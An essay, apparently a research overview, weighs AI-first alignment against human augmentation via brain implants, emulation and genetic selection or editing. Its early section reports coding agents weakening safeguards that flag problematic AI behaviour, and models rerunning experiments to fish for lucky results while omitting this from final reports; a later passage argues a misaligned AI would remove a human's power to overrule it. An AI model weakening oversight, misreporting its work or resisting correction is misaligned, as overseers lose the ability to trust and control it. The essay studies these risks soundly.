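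OpenAI is now trying a version of the AI-first plan. In September 2026 the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher and gives help with alignment as one reason for building it. The company admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

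OpenAI published new estimates in November of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Type of task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
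| Watching training runs for problems | Not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | Not given | 25% (August to October) |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and on the longer ones it nearly tripled. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better AI may not explain the whole increase. But the researchers do find the agents useful. When a survey posed a hypothetical choice, the median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the agents.

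The agents still depend heavily on people. If a project needed five of the longer tasks in a row, and each succeeded independently 35 per cent of the time, the agents would finish it unaided only about 0.5 per cent of the time. But people can notice a failure and try again, which makes the agents much more useful than they would be on their own. People can do this less easily in alignment research, where a failure may look like a success.

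OpenAI's safety work has grown mainly through ordinary means, as far as the figures show. Contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, which the company connected to new hires, staff moving from other work and the aftermath of a security incident in July. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Anyone who wants to hand alignment research to such agents would first have to prevent this.

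A test by the research group Epoch AI is closer to original research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models to invent a new way of training AI. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. The testers compared the results with a training method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

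OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. But its method made training much slower, and when the testers accounted for that and excluded gains made outside the rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. The training data for two newer models probably included the human method, but the models still didn't fully match it, so both inventing an idea and carrying out a known one were difficult.

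The models' reports are more worrying for the AI-first strategy than their scores. When they made little progress, both models reran nearly identical experiments and benefited from lucky results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In their final reports, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol left them out. Epoch's staff were able to discover this because the task had a numerical score and they could read the models' working. A misleading report about a conceptual question in alignment would be much harder to expose.

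Epoch also tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

These tests measure AI research in general, not alignment research specifically, and they go out of date quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a mixed conclusion in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Current AI systems are not ready to take over alignment research, but no augmented researchers exist either, and augmentation would have to compete with AI systems many generations later. The case for waiting therefore depends much more on whether people can trust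 AI systems to do the research than on how capable those systems are.

### Augmentation after safe AI

If the AI-first strategy succeeds, people could still have augmentation afterwards. A reader of TsviBT's overview of augmentation methods was surprised that it did not list handing the problem to an advanced AI of the near future. Another participant replied that this meant either doing nothing about augmentation or speeding up AI, which seemed bad. They added that AI might help with parts of the research, but biologists could start without it, and a lot of work would remain for humans. The first reader answered that AI would let people do the same hard work faster.

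A commenter on Muehlhauser's list proposed combining the two strategies more closely by building an AI whose only goal was to make humans smarter. Its designers would penalise any plan that made it even temporarily more intelligent than the people it was helping, although it would need some superhuman ability to begin. It would improve the members of a chosen group at about the same rate, so that nobody got far ahead. It would also give little weight to the distant future, leaving that to the augmented people. The commenter admitted that there were probably hundreds of other problems. The main problem is that making an AI reliably pursue such a carefully limited goal is itself an alignment problem.

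A more modest version would speed up biology using AI systems that are already safe enough. These systems would need to reason less about human psychology or computer security than an AI working on alignment would. Carlsmith accepts this advantage but notes that leading models have already learned about those subjects from internet text. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that AI built specifically for biotechnology might help with augmentation, but they would first shut down development of more general systems.

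## Merging with machines through brain interfaces or emulation

Some people expect that humanity will neither stop AI nor keep control of it from outside, so they hope to merge with it. Most of them want to use a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. A more radical proposal is brain emulation, in which a computer would simulate a person's scanned brain.

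### What Musk, Altman and Buterin hope for

In 2014 Elon Musk tweeted that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes this tweet and one from 2025 in which he said that humanity increasingly appeared to be exactly that. In 2016 he founded Neuralink to make brain implants. In an interview that year, which *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* quotes, he reasoned that if anyone who wanted a brain interface could have one, people would not need to fear an "evil dictator AI", because "we are the AI collectively".

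Musk imagines the AI as a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system, which handles drives and emotions, and the cortex, which does most of the reasoning. The blogger Tim Urban, quoted by the LessWrong writer niplav in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, explains that someone whose AI layer solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves, just as people say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry".

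Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, made a similar case in a 2017 essay called "The Merge". As The Nation (2026) recounts, he wrote that humans would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". They could start digital intelligence and then fade away, or they could merge with it. He favored merging mainly because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so they should be on the same team. He counted even a close friendship with a chatbot as one possible form of merger. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he took a calmer view, expecting that "the merge happens slowly" and that some people would choose to "plug in".

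Sam Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, a company that aims to build brain interfaces. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that it raised $252 million from OpenAI and others. Another founder, Alex Blania, said that a device to help people imagine and understand more was "equally important as AGI itself". OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) justifies the investment more modestly, saying that interfaces will let people express their intentions to AI more directly. Since Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs, the investment is weak evidence that the idea is sound.

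Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, came to favor merging through "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, the policy of speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he worried that even a kind superintelligence would leave humans with the status of pets. Merging seemed to him the most natural way to have superintelligence while people kept real power over their future. He proposed starting with software in which a person and an AI constantly respond to each other, then moving to brain interfaces. If a human takes part in every step of a decision, there is less reason to hand high-level planning to the AI. He also thought the public might accept this more readily than a demand simply to pause AI.

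These hopes combine three claims: that a faster connection to computers would make people smarter, that it would let them keep up with AI, and that an AI connected to human brains would do what humans want. Any one of them could be true without the others. For example, an implant might make its user much smarter without making the AI it connects to any safer.

### What implants do for people in 2026

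Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. Vance's profile for LIFE magazine, *The Merge*, describes how a surgeon removed a circle of skull and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, which controls movement. The electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons, and software turns it into cursor movements. Arbaugh can now play chess and video games by thinking about where the cursor should go.

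Speech implants have advanced further. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which sound he is attempting, and a language model predicts the most likely words. Over 19 months he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present. He produced about 183,000 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and he kept a full-time job. He rated 92 per cent of the sentences at least mostly correct.

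In October Neuralink announced that a participant in its speech trial had reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, cites a 2023 Stanford implant that reached 62 words a minute with 23.8 per cent wrong. In three years, accuracy has improved much more than speed. A month before Neuralink's announcement, its competitor Paradromics reported that its first participant had chatted with her grandchildren by phone.

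Few people use brain interfaces yet. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that American regulators have let Neuralink begin its first pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. The company has worked with just over 30 participants. About 120 people in China have had an implant for more than a month, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). In March, China's regulator became the first in the world to approve an invasive interface for sale. The system helps people with spinal injuries grasp objects by controlling an air-powered glove, and doctors have written 12 prescriptions for it.

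All of these devices read from the brain. A merger would also require writing to it, which Neuralink plans to do with Blindsight, an implant for blind people. The implant would turn a camera's images into electrical pulses in the visual cortex, which the user would see as spots of light. *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* (Loupia, 2026) reported in November that the company was waiting for regulators. On 3 December Musk said the first human operation was coming soon (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

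These are enormous gains for someone who cannot speak or move. But they restore abilities most people already have, and they don't make the user better at mathematics or philosophy.

### Does bandwidth limit thought?

Musk often complains that people exchange information with their computers very slowly, particularly when they type with their thumbs. If this is what limits their intelligence, a faster connection should increase it.

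Bostrom had already argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that sending the brain more data would do little unless engineers also upgraded the parts that interpret it, which make up most of the brain. The eye sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. A replacement for most of the brain would be an artificial general intelligence, and anyone who had one could use it without surgery. For most purposes, Bostrom thought, people could get the same benefits from a computer outside the head, without risking infection, bleeding or cognitive decline.

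In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" (2025), the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but think and act at only about ten. A fast typist, for example, hits ten keys a second, and each letter of English carries only about one bit because the letters before it make it fairly easy to guess. The rates for other skilled activities, from memorising cards to playing video games, are broadly similar. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would also communicate with a computer at about ten bits a second, so he could simply use a telephone.

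The same conversion, at five letters to a word, gives a rough comparison with the implants:

| Activity | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Fast typing | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's speech participant | 75 | 6 |
| Card and colleagues' participant at home | 56 | 5 |
| The same man moving a cursor | – | 3 |

The cursor figure comes from a target-selection test, so it is only loosely comparable. Ordinary speech and fast typing are faster than either speech implant. Implants will probably improve, but one that decodes attempted speech can't go much faster than its user can find the words.

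Even a perfect connection would save only the time people now spend on input and output. If that is a share *f* of their work and the interface makes it *s* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of the day typing, reading and looking things up. A brain interface that made these tasks ten times as fast would raise output by about 22 per cent, and one that made them instantaneous would raise it by 25 per cent. Either gain would be useful, but not comparable to a gain of 30 IQ points.

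But ten bits a second is only the rate at which people turn thoughts into behaviour, and the parts of a brain exchange far more than that among themselves. An implant that worked with these internal signals might improve thinking itself. niplav suggests that it could let people hold about 11 items in mind at once instead of about seven, remember things more reliably, or send someone a complicated idea without having to explain it. A larger working memory would make people smarter in the ordinary sense. Nobody knows how to build such an implant, though.

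### From a thousand connections to a million

TsviBT dismisses brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce". His basic objection is that programmers would have to write code that takes in signals from neurons and returns something a mind could use to think better, and nobody knows what that would be.

Researchers train speech implants by putting a sentence on a screen, asking the participant to say it, and adjusting the software until it produces that sentence. They have no similar target for a philosophical insight, because they don't know which signals would have made one more likely. Bostrom adds that each person's brain represents ideas in its own way, so code that worked for one brain might be useless in another.

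Current implants also have too few connections. TsviBT puts the number at fewer than 10,000 and guesses that a large effect on problem-solving would take more than a million. In 2024 Musk estimated that only about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's second recipient were providing signals, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from 1,024 electrodes to a million would take about ten doublings, or 70 years, though the money now going into the field could shorten this considerably.

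TsviBT also points out that electrodes currently kill more neurons than they record, and he calls the ratio of killed to recorded neurons the butcher number. The deaths would be concentrated in the areas the implant was meant to help, though the total may not be alarming, since a million electrodes killing ten neurons each would destroy about 0.01 per cent of the brain's 86 billion. Scar tissue weakens the signals over time, and electrodes miss some of the feedback that neurons give each other, which may be important for learning.

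Merge Labs hopes to read the brain with ultrasound instead of electrodes, its founders told Core Memory. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, compared with a few millimetres for the deepest current implants. Special proteins inside the neurons would make their activity easier to detect. The method resolves details of about a tenth of a millimetre, and a cube of cortex that wide contains a few dozen neurons, so without very good proteins it would blur them together. The company hasn't explained how it would get the proteins into the brain. The most likely way is gene therapy, but no existing one spreads widely enough, and a dose for an adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania, one of the founders, expects the work to take many years.

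Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) describes a simpler version that needs no surgery. The company images blood vessels through the skull and plans to infer brain activity from blood flow, which increases where neurons fire. Aleph calculates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, whereas ultrasound could record a million separate points throughout it. But blood flow takes seconds to respond to neurons that fire in milliseconds.

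Ultrasound might therefore solve the problems of damage and scale, at least for reading. It would not tell programmers what to write back.

### Linking brains to each other

TsviBT is more hopeful about connecting brain tissue to brain tissue, because nobody would have to write the missing code. Electrodes would read signals in one place and reproduce them in another, and the neurons at both ends would learn to use the connection, as neurons do when a brain develops. He compares this to genetic methods, which also copy something that already works in nature.

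One version would add artificial connections within a single brain. White matter, which connects distant regions, makes up about half of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that long-distance communication is important for intelligence. White matter is also slow and bulky compared with metal wire or optical fibre. Adding millions of artificial links might therefore help, but this version needs more connections than the others.

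Another approach would link two people's brains, so that they could communicate faster than in speech and might share thoughts they can't put into words. TsviBT guesses that this could be useful with perhaps a hundredth as many connections, close to the number implants may soon offer. He also mentions connecting a person to lab-grown neurons, which could in principle be scaled up indefinitely if anyone could grow tissue that thinks usefully.

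His preference is reasonable, but it rests on a guess about how well adult brains would adapt. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a normal brain, and they have been there since childhood. Two adults with 10,000 links between them might gain only an odd new way of sending messages. TsviBT himself doubts that linking two people would greatly improve their philosophical ability. If it did work, it would produce smarter humans who could work on alignment, rather than the merger with AI that Musk and Altman want.

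### Keeping up with AI

Even if interfaces made people much smarter, AI would continue to improve. niplav argues that an implant multiplies a person's ability by some fixed amount, while AI can go on getting faster and larger. If AI's ability doubles every *T* years, an implant that makes people *k* times as capable keeps them level for an extra

*T* × log₂ *k* years.

If AI ability doubled every year, an implant that doubled human ability would delay AI overtaking humans by one year, and one that multiplied it by ten would delay it by about three years and four months. Ability is not really a single number, but AI would eventually overtake any fixed gain if it kept improving. Repeated upgrades could extend the delay, but each would need new surgery or new biology, while an AI company can install better software overnight.

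A person joined to an AI gains when the AI improves, but only while the person still contributes something. In chess, teams of humans and computers could once beat computers alone, but the programs eventually became so strong that human advice was of little use. niplav expects the same to happen in general, because the weaker partner limits what the pair can do. Once the AI is much stronger than the human, a company that removes the human gets a faster system.

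Governments could require companies to keep people involved. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* favours "accelerated fusion of man and machine" partly because limits on AI would require extraordinary surveillance and coercion. But if unmerged AI is more competitive, keeping merged humans in charge also requires limits, because someone would have to stop companies from building systems with no human in them. That is not obviously easier than stopping them from building superintelligence.

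### Would a merged AI do what people want?

niplav searched for an explanation of how merging would make AI safe and found none that was detailed enough to assess, so the essay works through several possibilities.

One proposal is to use a brain implant to tell the AI what people value. The AI would describe possible outcomes, the implant would read how much the person liked each one, and the AI would pursue the ones they liked most. But people can already rate outcomes with a keyboard, so an implant would be an improvement only if it could read someone's true values directly, and niplav doubts that the brain stores these separately from its habits and plans. The AI might also learn to produce the brain signal without producing anything the person would value on reflection.

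Humans could also do the thinking that is most dangerous to leave to a machine, such as long-term planning. This is close to Buterin's proposal and seems the most promising option. It makes sense while AI systems plan worse than people, or not much better. Once they plan much better, the human planner would be approving steps whose consequences only the AI understood.

A person might instead have the power to overrule the AI at any moment. But if the AI's aims differ from the person's, it has a reason to remove that power, since the person could use it to thwart those aims. niplav concludes that merging makes an AI safe only if it is already aligned or doesn't pursue its goals so single-mindedly. Musk's comparison with the limbic system fails for the same reason, because the limbic system, unlike such an AI, has no plans of its own and is not better at planning than the cortex.

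An interface could even make matters worse, because an AI able to write to someone's brain might be able to take control of them. People are used to resisting manipulation through speech, but they have no experience of resisting it when it acts directly on their neurons. Read-only access would remove this danger, but also much of the appeal of merging. The feeling of unity that Musk hopes for is a risk in itself, since a person who experiences the AI's suggestions as their own thoughts loses the easiest way to notice that they came from the AI.

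Interfaces could still help alignment in more ordinary ways. Brain data might improve methods for teaching AI what people want, and a researcher with an implant might follow an AI's reasoning more quickly. After collecting the arguments, niplav raised the estimated value of such work by a factor of about 1.5. But niplav still preferred interpretability research, partly because people building more powerful AI could use the same implants.

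### How a brain emulation would work

Emulation avoids most of these difficulties, because the person would already be software. Bostrom divides the process into three steps. First, a laboratory preserves a brain, cuts it into very thin slices and photographs them with electron microscopes. Software then traces every neuron and connection in the images and works out how each one behaves. Finally, a computer runs the resulting model, with a simulated or robotic body to provide senses. Engineers could do this without understanding how thinking works, as long as they understood how neurons work.

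TsviBT lists things that would be possible with an emulated person but not a biological one. The emulation could run on faster or larger hardware, and programmers could inspect any part of the mind, repeat a thought exactly, or test a change on a copy. At a hundred times normal speed, the emulation would experience a year in less than four days. None of this automatically makes a mind smarter, and someone would still have to discover which changes do.

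Brain scanning has made progress. In 2024 an international team published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Researchers then simulated it, using the same very simple model for every neuron, and correctly predicted which cells respond to sugar and trigger feeding. In 2025 another project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with roughly 200,000 cells and 523 million connections.

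A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. When researchers at Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024, the images took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, images of the whole brain, which is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes. Better microscopes and AI that traces neurons automatically could eventually make a scan affordable, and AI in particular is improving fast.

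Simulating what happens inside neurons may be the harder problem. According to TsviBT, scientists have some understanding of the processes that take less than a second, but know little about those that take more than about five. Thinking depends on the slow processes, which include much of how a brain learns and changes its state. The simulated fly does not learn. A wiring map also doesn't directly show how strong each connection is or how it will change. Biologists have had the wiring map of a small worm with only 302 neurons since 1986, but decades of work have not produced a complete working copy of it.

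Checking an emulation would be difficult too. If a simulated human brain produced nonsense, its makers might not know which of billions of parts was wrong, and each full test would be extremely expensive.

### When part of a brain is enough

Emulation is the form of augmentation most likely to turn into AI, because a project that fails to copy any particular person could still discover how the brain learns. If researchers worked out how a patch of cortex learns from experience, engineers could build the same method into a machine, enlarge it and train it on whatever they liked, without needing anyone's memories or character. Bostrom calls the result neuromorphic AI. He feared that it might be more dangerous than either a faithful emulation or an AI designed from scratch, and that a push for emulation could therefore backfire.

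The order in which parts of the brain might be modeled makes this worse. TsviBT notes that the structures beneath the cortex, which are heavily involved in what people care about, are more varied than the cortex and would take much more work to model. A hurried project might get the reasoning right first and fill in the motives by trial and error, so it could produce a mind that thinks like a human but wants something quite different. He considers this danger greater for emulation than for any other method of augmentation, since the others all start with a living human brain.

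When Bostrom wrote, neuromorphic AI looked like one of the likelier ways for machines to reach human level. By 2026, companies had built systems that prove famous theorems without copying a brain, so a leak from emulation research would add less to the danger than it once would have. It could still add a good deal, because AI companies would find the brain's method of learning very valuable. People learn to speak and reason after hearing perhaps a few hundred million words, while the leading language models train on trillions.

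A complete emulation might help greatly with safety. niplav thinks that emulated humans would keep most human values and could do years of alignment research in a short time. They would be more trustworthy than an AI that only imitates people, which may behave quite differently in situations unlike its training. But whoever owned the hardware would decide what the emulations worked on, and a company could just as easily have a thousand of them build more powerful AI.

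This helps explain why people who agree about the dangers of AI disagree about emulation. Soares and Yudkowsky have named uploading as one way to produce the smarter people they want, while TsviBT considers it harder, more speculative and riskier than improving a living brain. Soares and Yudkowsky would stop AI development first, but their ban would also have to cover simulated pieces of brain. Otherwise, the research meant to make use of the pause could end it.

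## Genetic and biological proposals

Genetic methods don't require anyone to understand how the brain produces thought. Researchers compare the genomes and test scores of many people, identify which genetic variants are more common among high scorers, and look for ways to combine more of those variants in one child. The child's brain then grows in the ordinary way. TsviBT, who doubts implants and fears emulation, says that engineering the genomes of future children "is the way that will work."

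### Algernon's law

If a simple change could make people smarter with no disadvantages, evolution should already have made it. Writers on LessWrong call this Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", whose surgically enhanced intelligence does not last. In TsviBT's version, any change to the brain that evolution could have made but didn't must have been neutral or harmful, on balance, for leaving descendants. If intelligence itself helped people leave descendants, a change that raises it must either have an offsetting disadvantage or be one that evolution could not have made.

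Augmentation might still raise intelligence where natural selection has not. Some of the old disadvantages of higher intelligence have shrunk, as Bostrom and Ord argued about the need for more food and the risks of childbirth. People may also choose higher intelligence even if it means having fewer children, a tradeoff natural selection would not favour. Engineers can use materials that no animal could grow, though that helps implants more than genetics.

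Genetic methods could improve on evolution mainly through stronger selection. Every child is born with new mutations, and slightly harmful ones can stay in a population for many generations because natural selection is too weak to remove them all. Someone with far fewer of them might have a better brain without any drawback. No such person has ever existed, because the chance of inheriting so many good variants at once is tiny, but a laboratory could select much more strongly than nature does.

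Ancient DNA also provides some evidence that human intelligence had not settled at an evolutionary optimum. Chase Denecke, an entrepreneur who worked on embryo selection and then on gene editing, has pointed to samples from Europe in which a polygenic score for intelligence rises over the past 9,000 years. Another participant in the same discussion put most of the rise in the period when farming spread. The score is based on modern people, so it may work badly for people who lived so differently.

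Algernon's law is a better argument against drugs than against genetic selection. A drug that raises or lowers one brain chemical does something that a single mutation could have done, and evolution has had many chances to keep such a mutation.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method that parents can already buy. After in-vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads DNA from a few cells of each embryo, and software uses it to calculate a polygenic score. The doctor then transfers the embryo the parents prefer.

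The expected gain is easy to calculate. Suppose the score explains 12 per cent of the differences in IQ across the population, which is about what TsviBT assumes. Its correlation with IQ is then √0.12, or about 0.35. Brothers and sisters resemble each other genetically, so only half of the score's variance remains among the embryos of one couple. If *R*² is the share of variance the score explains, and the best of *n* embryos lies on average *i* standard deviations above the mean of the group, then

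gain in IQ points = *i* × 15 × √(*R*²/2).

For ten embryos *i* is about 1.54, so a 12 per cent score gives 1.54 × 3.7, or 5.7 points.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, published a table of possible gains that is much more optimistic. They assumed that predicted IQs among a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, about twice the figure above. That requires a score that captures essentially all the genetic influences that simply add together. The first column of gains below is theirs, and the other two come from the formula:

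| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom | Score explains 12% | Score explains 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 11.9 | 7.6 |

The last column uses a figure from the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev, who argues in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that scores should be judged by their accuracy within families. Across a whole population, a score can do well partly by picking out children whose parents were richer or better educated. The blogger Scott Alexander says in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* that companies should therefore test their scores on pairs of siblings, to see whether the one with the higher score does better. Gusev reports that the best IQ score explained only 4.9 per cent of the variance within families. Studies of siblings suggest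 that even a perfect score of the usual kind would explain about 14 per cent, which gives 6 IQ points for the best of ten embryos.

Other estimates fall in between. Branwen (2017), in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, took 33 per cent as the limit and estimated a gain of 9 points for the best of ten embryos. Estimates of the ceiling differ by a factor of about two, but none of the writers expects embryo selection to produce geniuses.

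In practice many couples would gain less, because they don't have ten embryos. Constantin (2024) says in *Superbabies* that a typical IVF cycle produces about five, and with a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, the best of five would gain about 4.3 points. Gusev notes that the same person's IQ score differs by 8 points on average between two tests a month apart. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so a sibling picked at random would still have a higher IQ than the best of five about 39 per cent of the time.

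Collecting more embryos doesn't help much. With the 12 per cent score, going from 100 embryos to 1,000 adds less than 3 points, because embryos become rapidly rarer as scores rise above the average.

### From five points to fifty

TsviBT's calculation uses the same kind of score but assumes much stronger selection. If a laboratory could make a genome whose score was 10 standard deviations above average, and the correlation between score and IQ is at least one third, the child's expected IQ would be more than 3.3 standard deviations above average, a gain of about 50 points. About one person in 10²³ would have a genome with that score by chance.

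The result depends on the quality of the score. With Gusev's figure of 4.9 per cent, the correlation is only 0.22, and the same selection yields about 33 points. Reaching TsviBT's target of 7 SD above the mean from average parents would take about 20 SD of selection on the 12 per cent score. That would require either better data or a method twice as strong as the one in the calculation.

Shulman and Bostrom discussed one way to select so strongly, called iterated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm in the laboratory, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again. A human generation would then last months instead of decades. Their table limits the gain to 65 IQ points for five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten, and 130 for ten rounds. Returns diminish because the useful variation gradually runs out. If it worked, ten rounds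 of selection would change the world in a way that a single round would not.

A later proposal, iterated meiotic selection, would save steps by working with single cells instead of embryos. Meiosis is the cell division that makes eggs or sperm, shuffling a person's chromosomes and halving their number. Scientists can't yet trigger it in cells that keep growing in a dish. If they learn to, they could select the best of the resulting cells, fuse them and start again. TsviBT estimates very roughly that this would provide more than 10 standard deviations of selection in a few months for about $100,000.

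Chromosome selection would mean choosing each chromosome separately instead of choosing among complete embryos. An embryo with an excellent copy of chromosome 1 usually has a mediocre copy of chromosome 2, so choosing complete embryos leaves many good chromosomes unused. If this were possible and all 23 chromosomes mattered equally, choosing the best of ten copies of each would gain √23 (about 4.8) times as much as choosing the best of ten complete sets, which would raise a gain of 5.7 points to about 27. Denecke and his co-founder, Kman Korpan, suggest using tiny instruments to move chromosomes from several sperm into one egg. They say almost nobody has worked on this, and guess that a year and $1–3 million would show whether it is realistic.

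The last route is gene editing, the main subject of Denecke and Korpan's *How to Make Superbabies* (2025). They calculate that the best of 500 embryos would be about 12 IQ points above its parents, while 500 edits to one embryo would add about 50. Editing gains more because it can introduce good variants one at a time, whereas selection relies on chance to combine them. Branwen's abandoned notes, *Embryo editing for intelligence*, point out that editing would also work for a couple with only one viable embryo, who could not use selection.

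Scientists can't make 500 edits to an embryo. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, injected the editing tools soon after fertilisation. Denecke and Korpan think this approach could allow perhaps five edits, since the time is short and too many editors kill the cell. They would instead edit stem cells in a dish, check the results, discard damaged cells, grow copies of the good ones and repeat. They cite a record of about ten edits for this method.

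### The chemical marks

All these stronger methods produce a cell with an unusual genome, and someone must then turn that cell into a healthy baby. This requires the right chemical marks on the DNA as well as the right sequence. The marks determine which genes are active, and they have a special pattern in eggs and sperm. Some genes, for example, are active only in the copy from the mother or only in the copy from the father, which is called imprinting. Cells that have spent months in a dish tend to lose this pattern, and embryos made from them may die or develop badly.

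TsviBT considers this the main bottleneck. Scientists don't fully know which marks a healthy embryo needs, and don't know how to restore them reliably.

Denecke and Korpan put their hopes in a discovery by the stem-cell biologist Sergiy Velychko. Scientists usually make stem cells by switching on four proteins in a skin cell. Velychko changed one amino acid in one of these proteins, which made it bind to its partner protein about a thousand times more strongly. Further changes led to a protein called super-SOX, which produced stem cells about 50 times as efficiently. The cells also resembled those of a very early embryo, which can still form a whole body. When Velychko's team made mice from them, one cell line led to live births 90 per cent of the time.

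This is impressive, but the mice also showed some loss of imprinting, and the cells cannot form a placenta, so they need a donor embryo to supply one. The best cell line also carried extra inserted genes, which would be undesirable in a child. Denecke and Korpan accept that the next step is to make healthy monkeys that survive to adulthood. Velychko needed $4 million for the first part of that work, and the two raised about $100,000 for him in the year after publication.

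One alternative is to grow eggs from stem cells, which several companies are trying to do. This would allow an engineered genome on the mother's side only. Doctors might also edit the cells that produce sperm and return them to the testicles, where normal sperm development would restore the epigenetic marks. Cloning from an edited cell works in cattle but causes too many birth defects for use in humans. Having several routes makes success more likely, but a method that produces a healthy calf 90% of the time would still be unacceptable for children.

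### Editing the brains of adults

In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, Denecke and Korpan (2023) proposed editing genes in the brains of living adults to make alignment researchers smarter before AGI arrived. Editing embryos would not help in time, and adults can also consent to the procedure. Denecke and Korpan later turned to embryos.

Their model assumes about 20,000 variants that affect intelligence, each worth roughly 0.2 IQ points on average. Edits in an adult would do much less than the same edits in an embryo, for five reasons. Perhaps half of the intended changes would succeed in a typical brain cell. A variant might have half its normal effect, because some genes do their work while the brain is growing. Editing tools can reach about 90 per cent of the variants, 98 per cent of those lie in regions that are reasonably safe to edit, and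 accidental damage might cancel 5 per cent of the benefit. Altogether,

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21,

so 79 per cent of the effect disappears. With the genetic data of 2023, perfect edits to an embryo would have added at most about 30 points, which leaves an adult with about six.

The proposal looked exciting because the model predicted much larger gains with better data. Researchers had IQ scores for only about 135,000 people with known genomes. With scores for three million, 2,500 edits might add more than 100 IQ points, even in an adult. Denecke and Korpan blame the shortage on a taboo, and note that researchers have collected more than three million genomes paired with years of education, a less controversial proxy for intelligence.

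Denecke and Korpan would deliver the editors in bubbles of fat like those in some Covid vaccines. The bubbles would travel in the blood, avoid getting stuck in the liver, cross the barrier that protects the brain, and enter most of the brain's roughly 200 billion cells. Each cell would need hundreds of edits. The most simultaneous edits they found in the literature was 31, in a type of cell that is unusually easy to edit.

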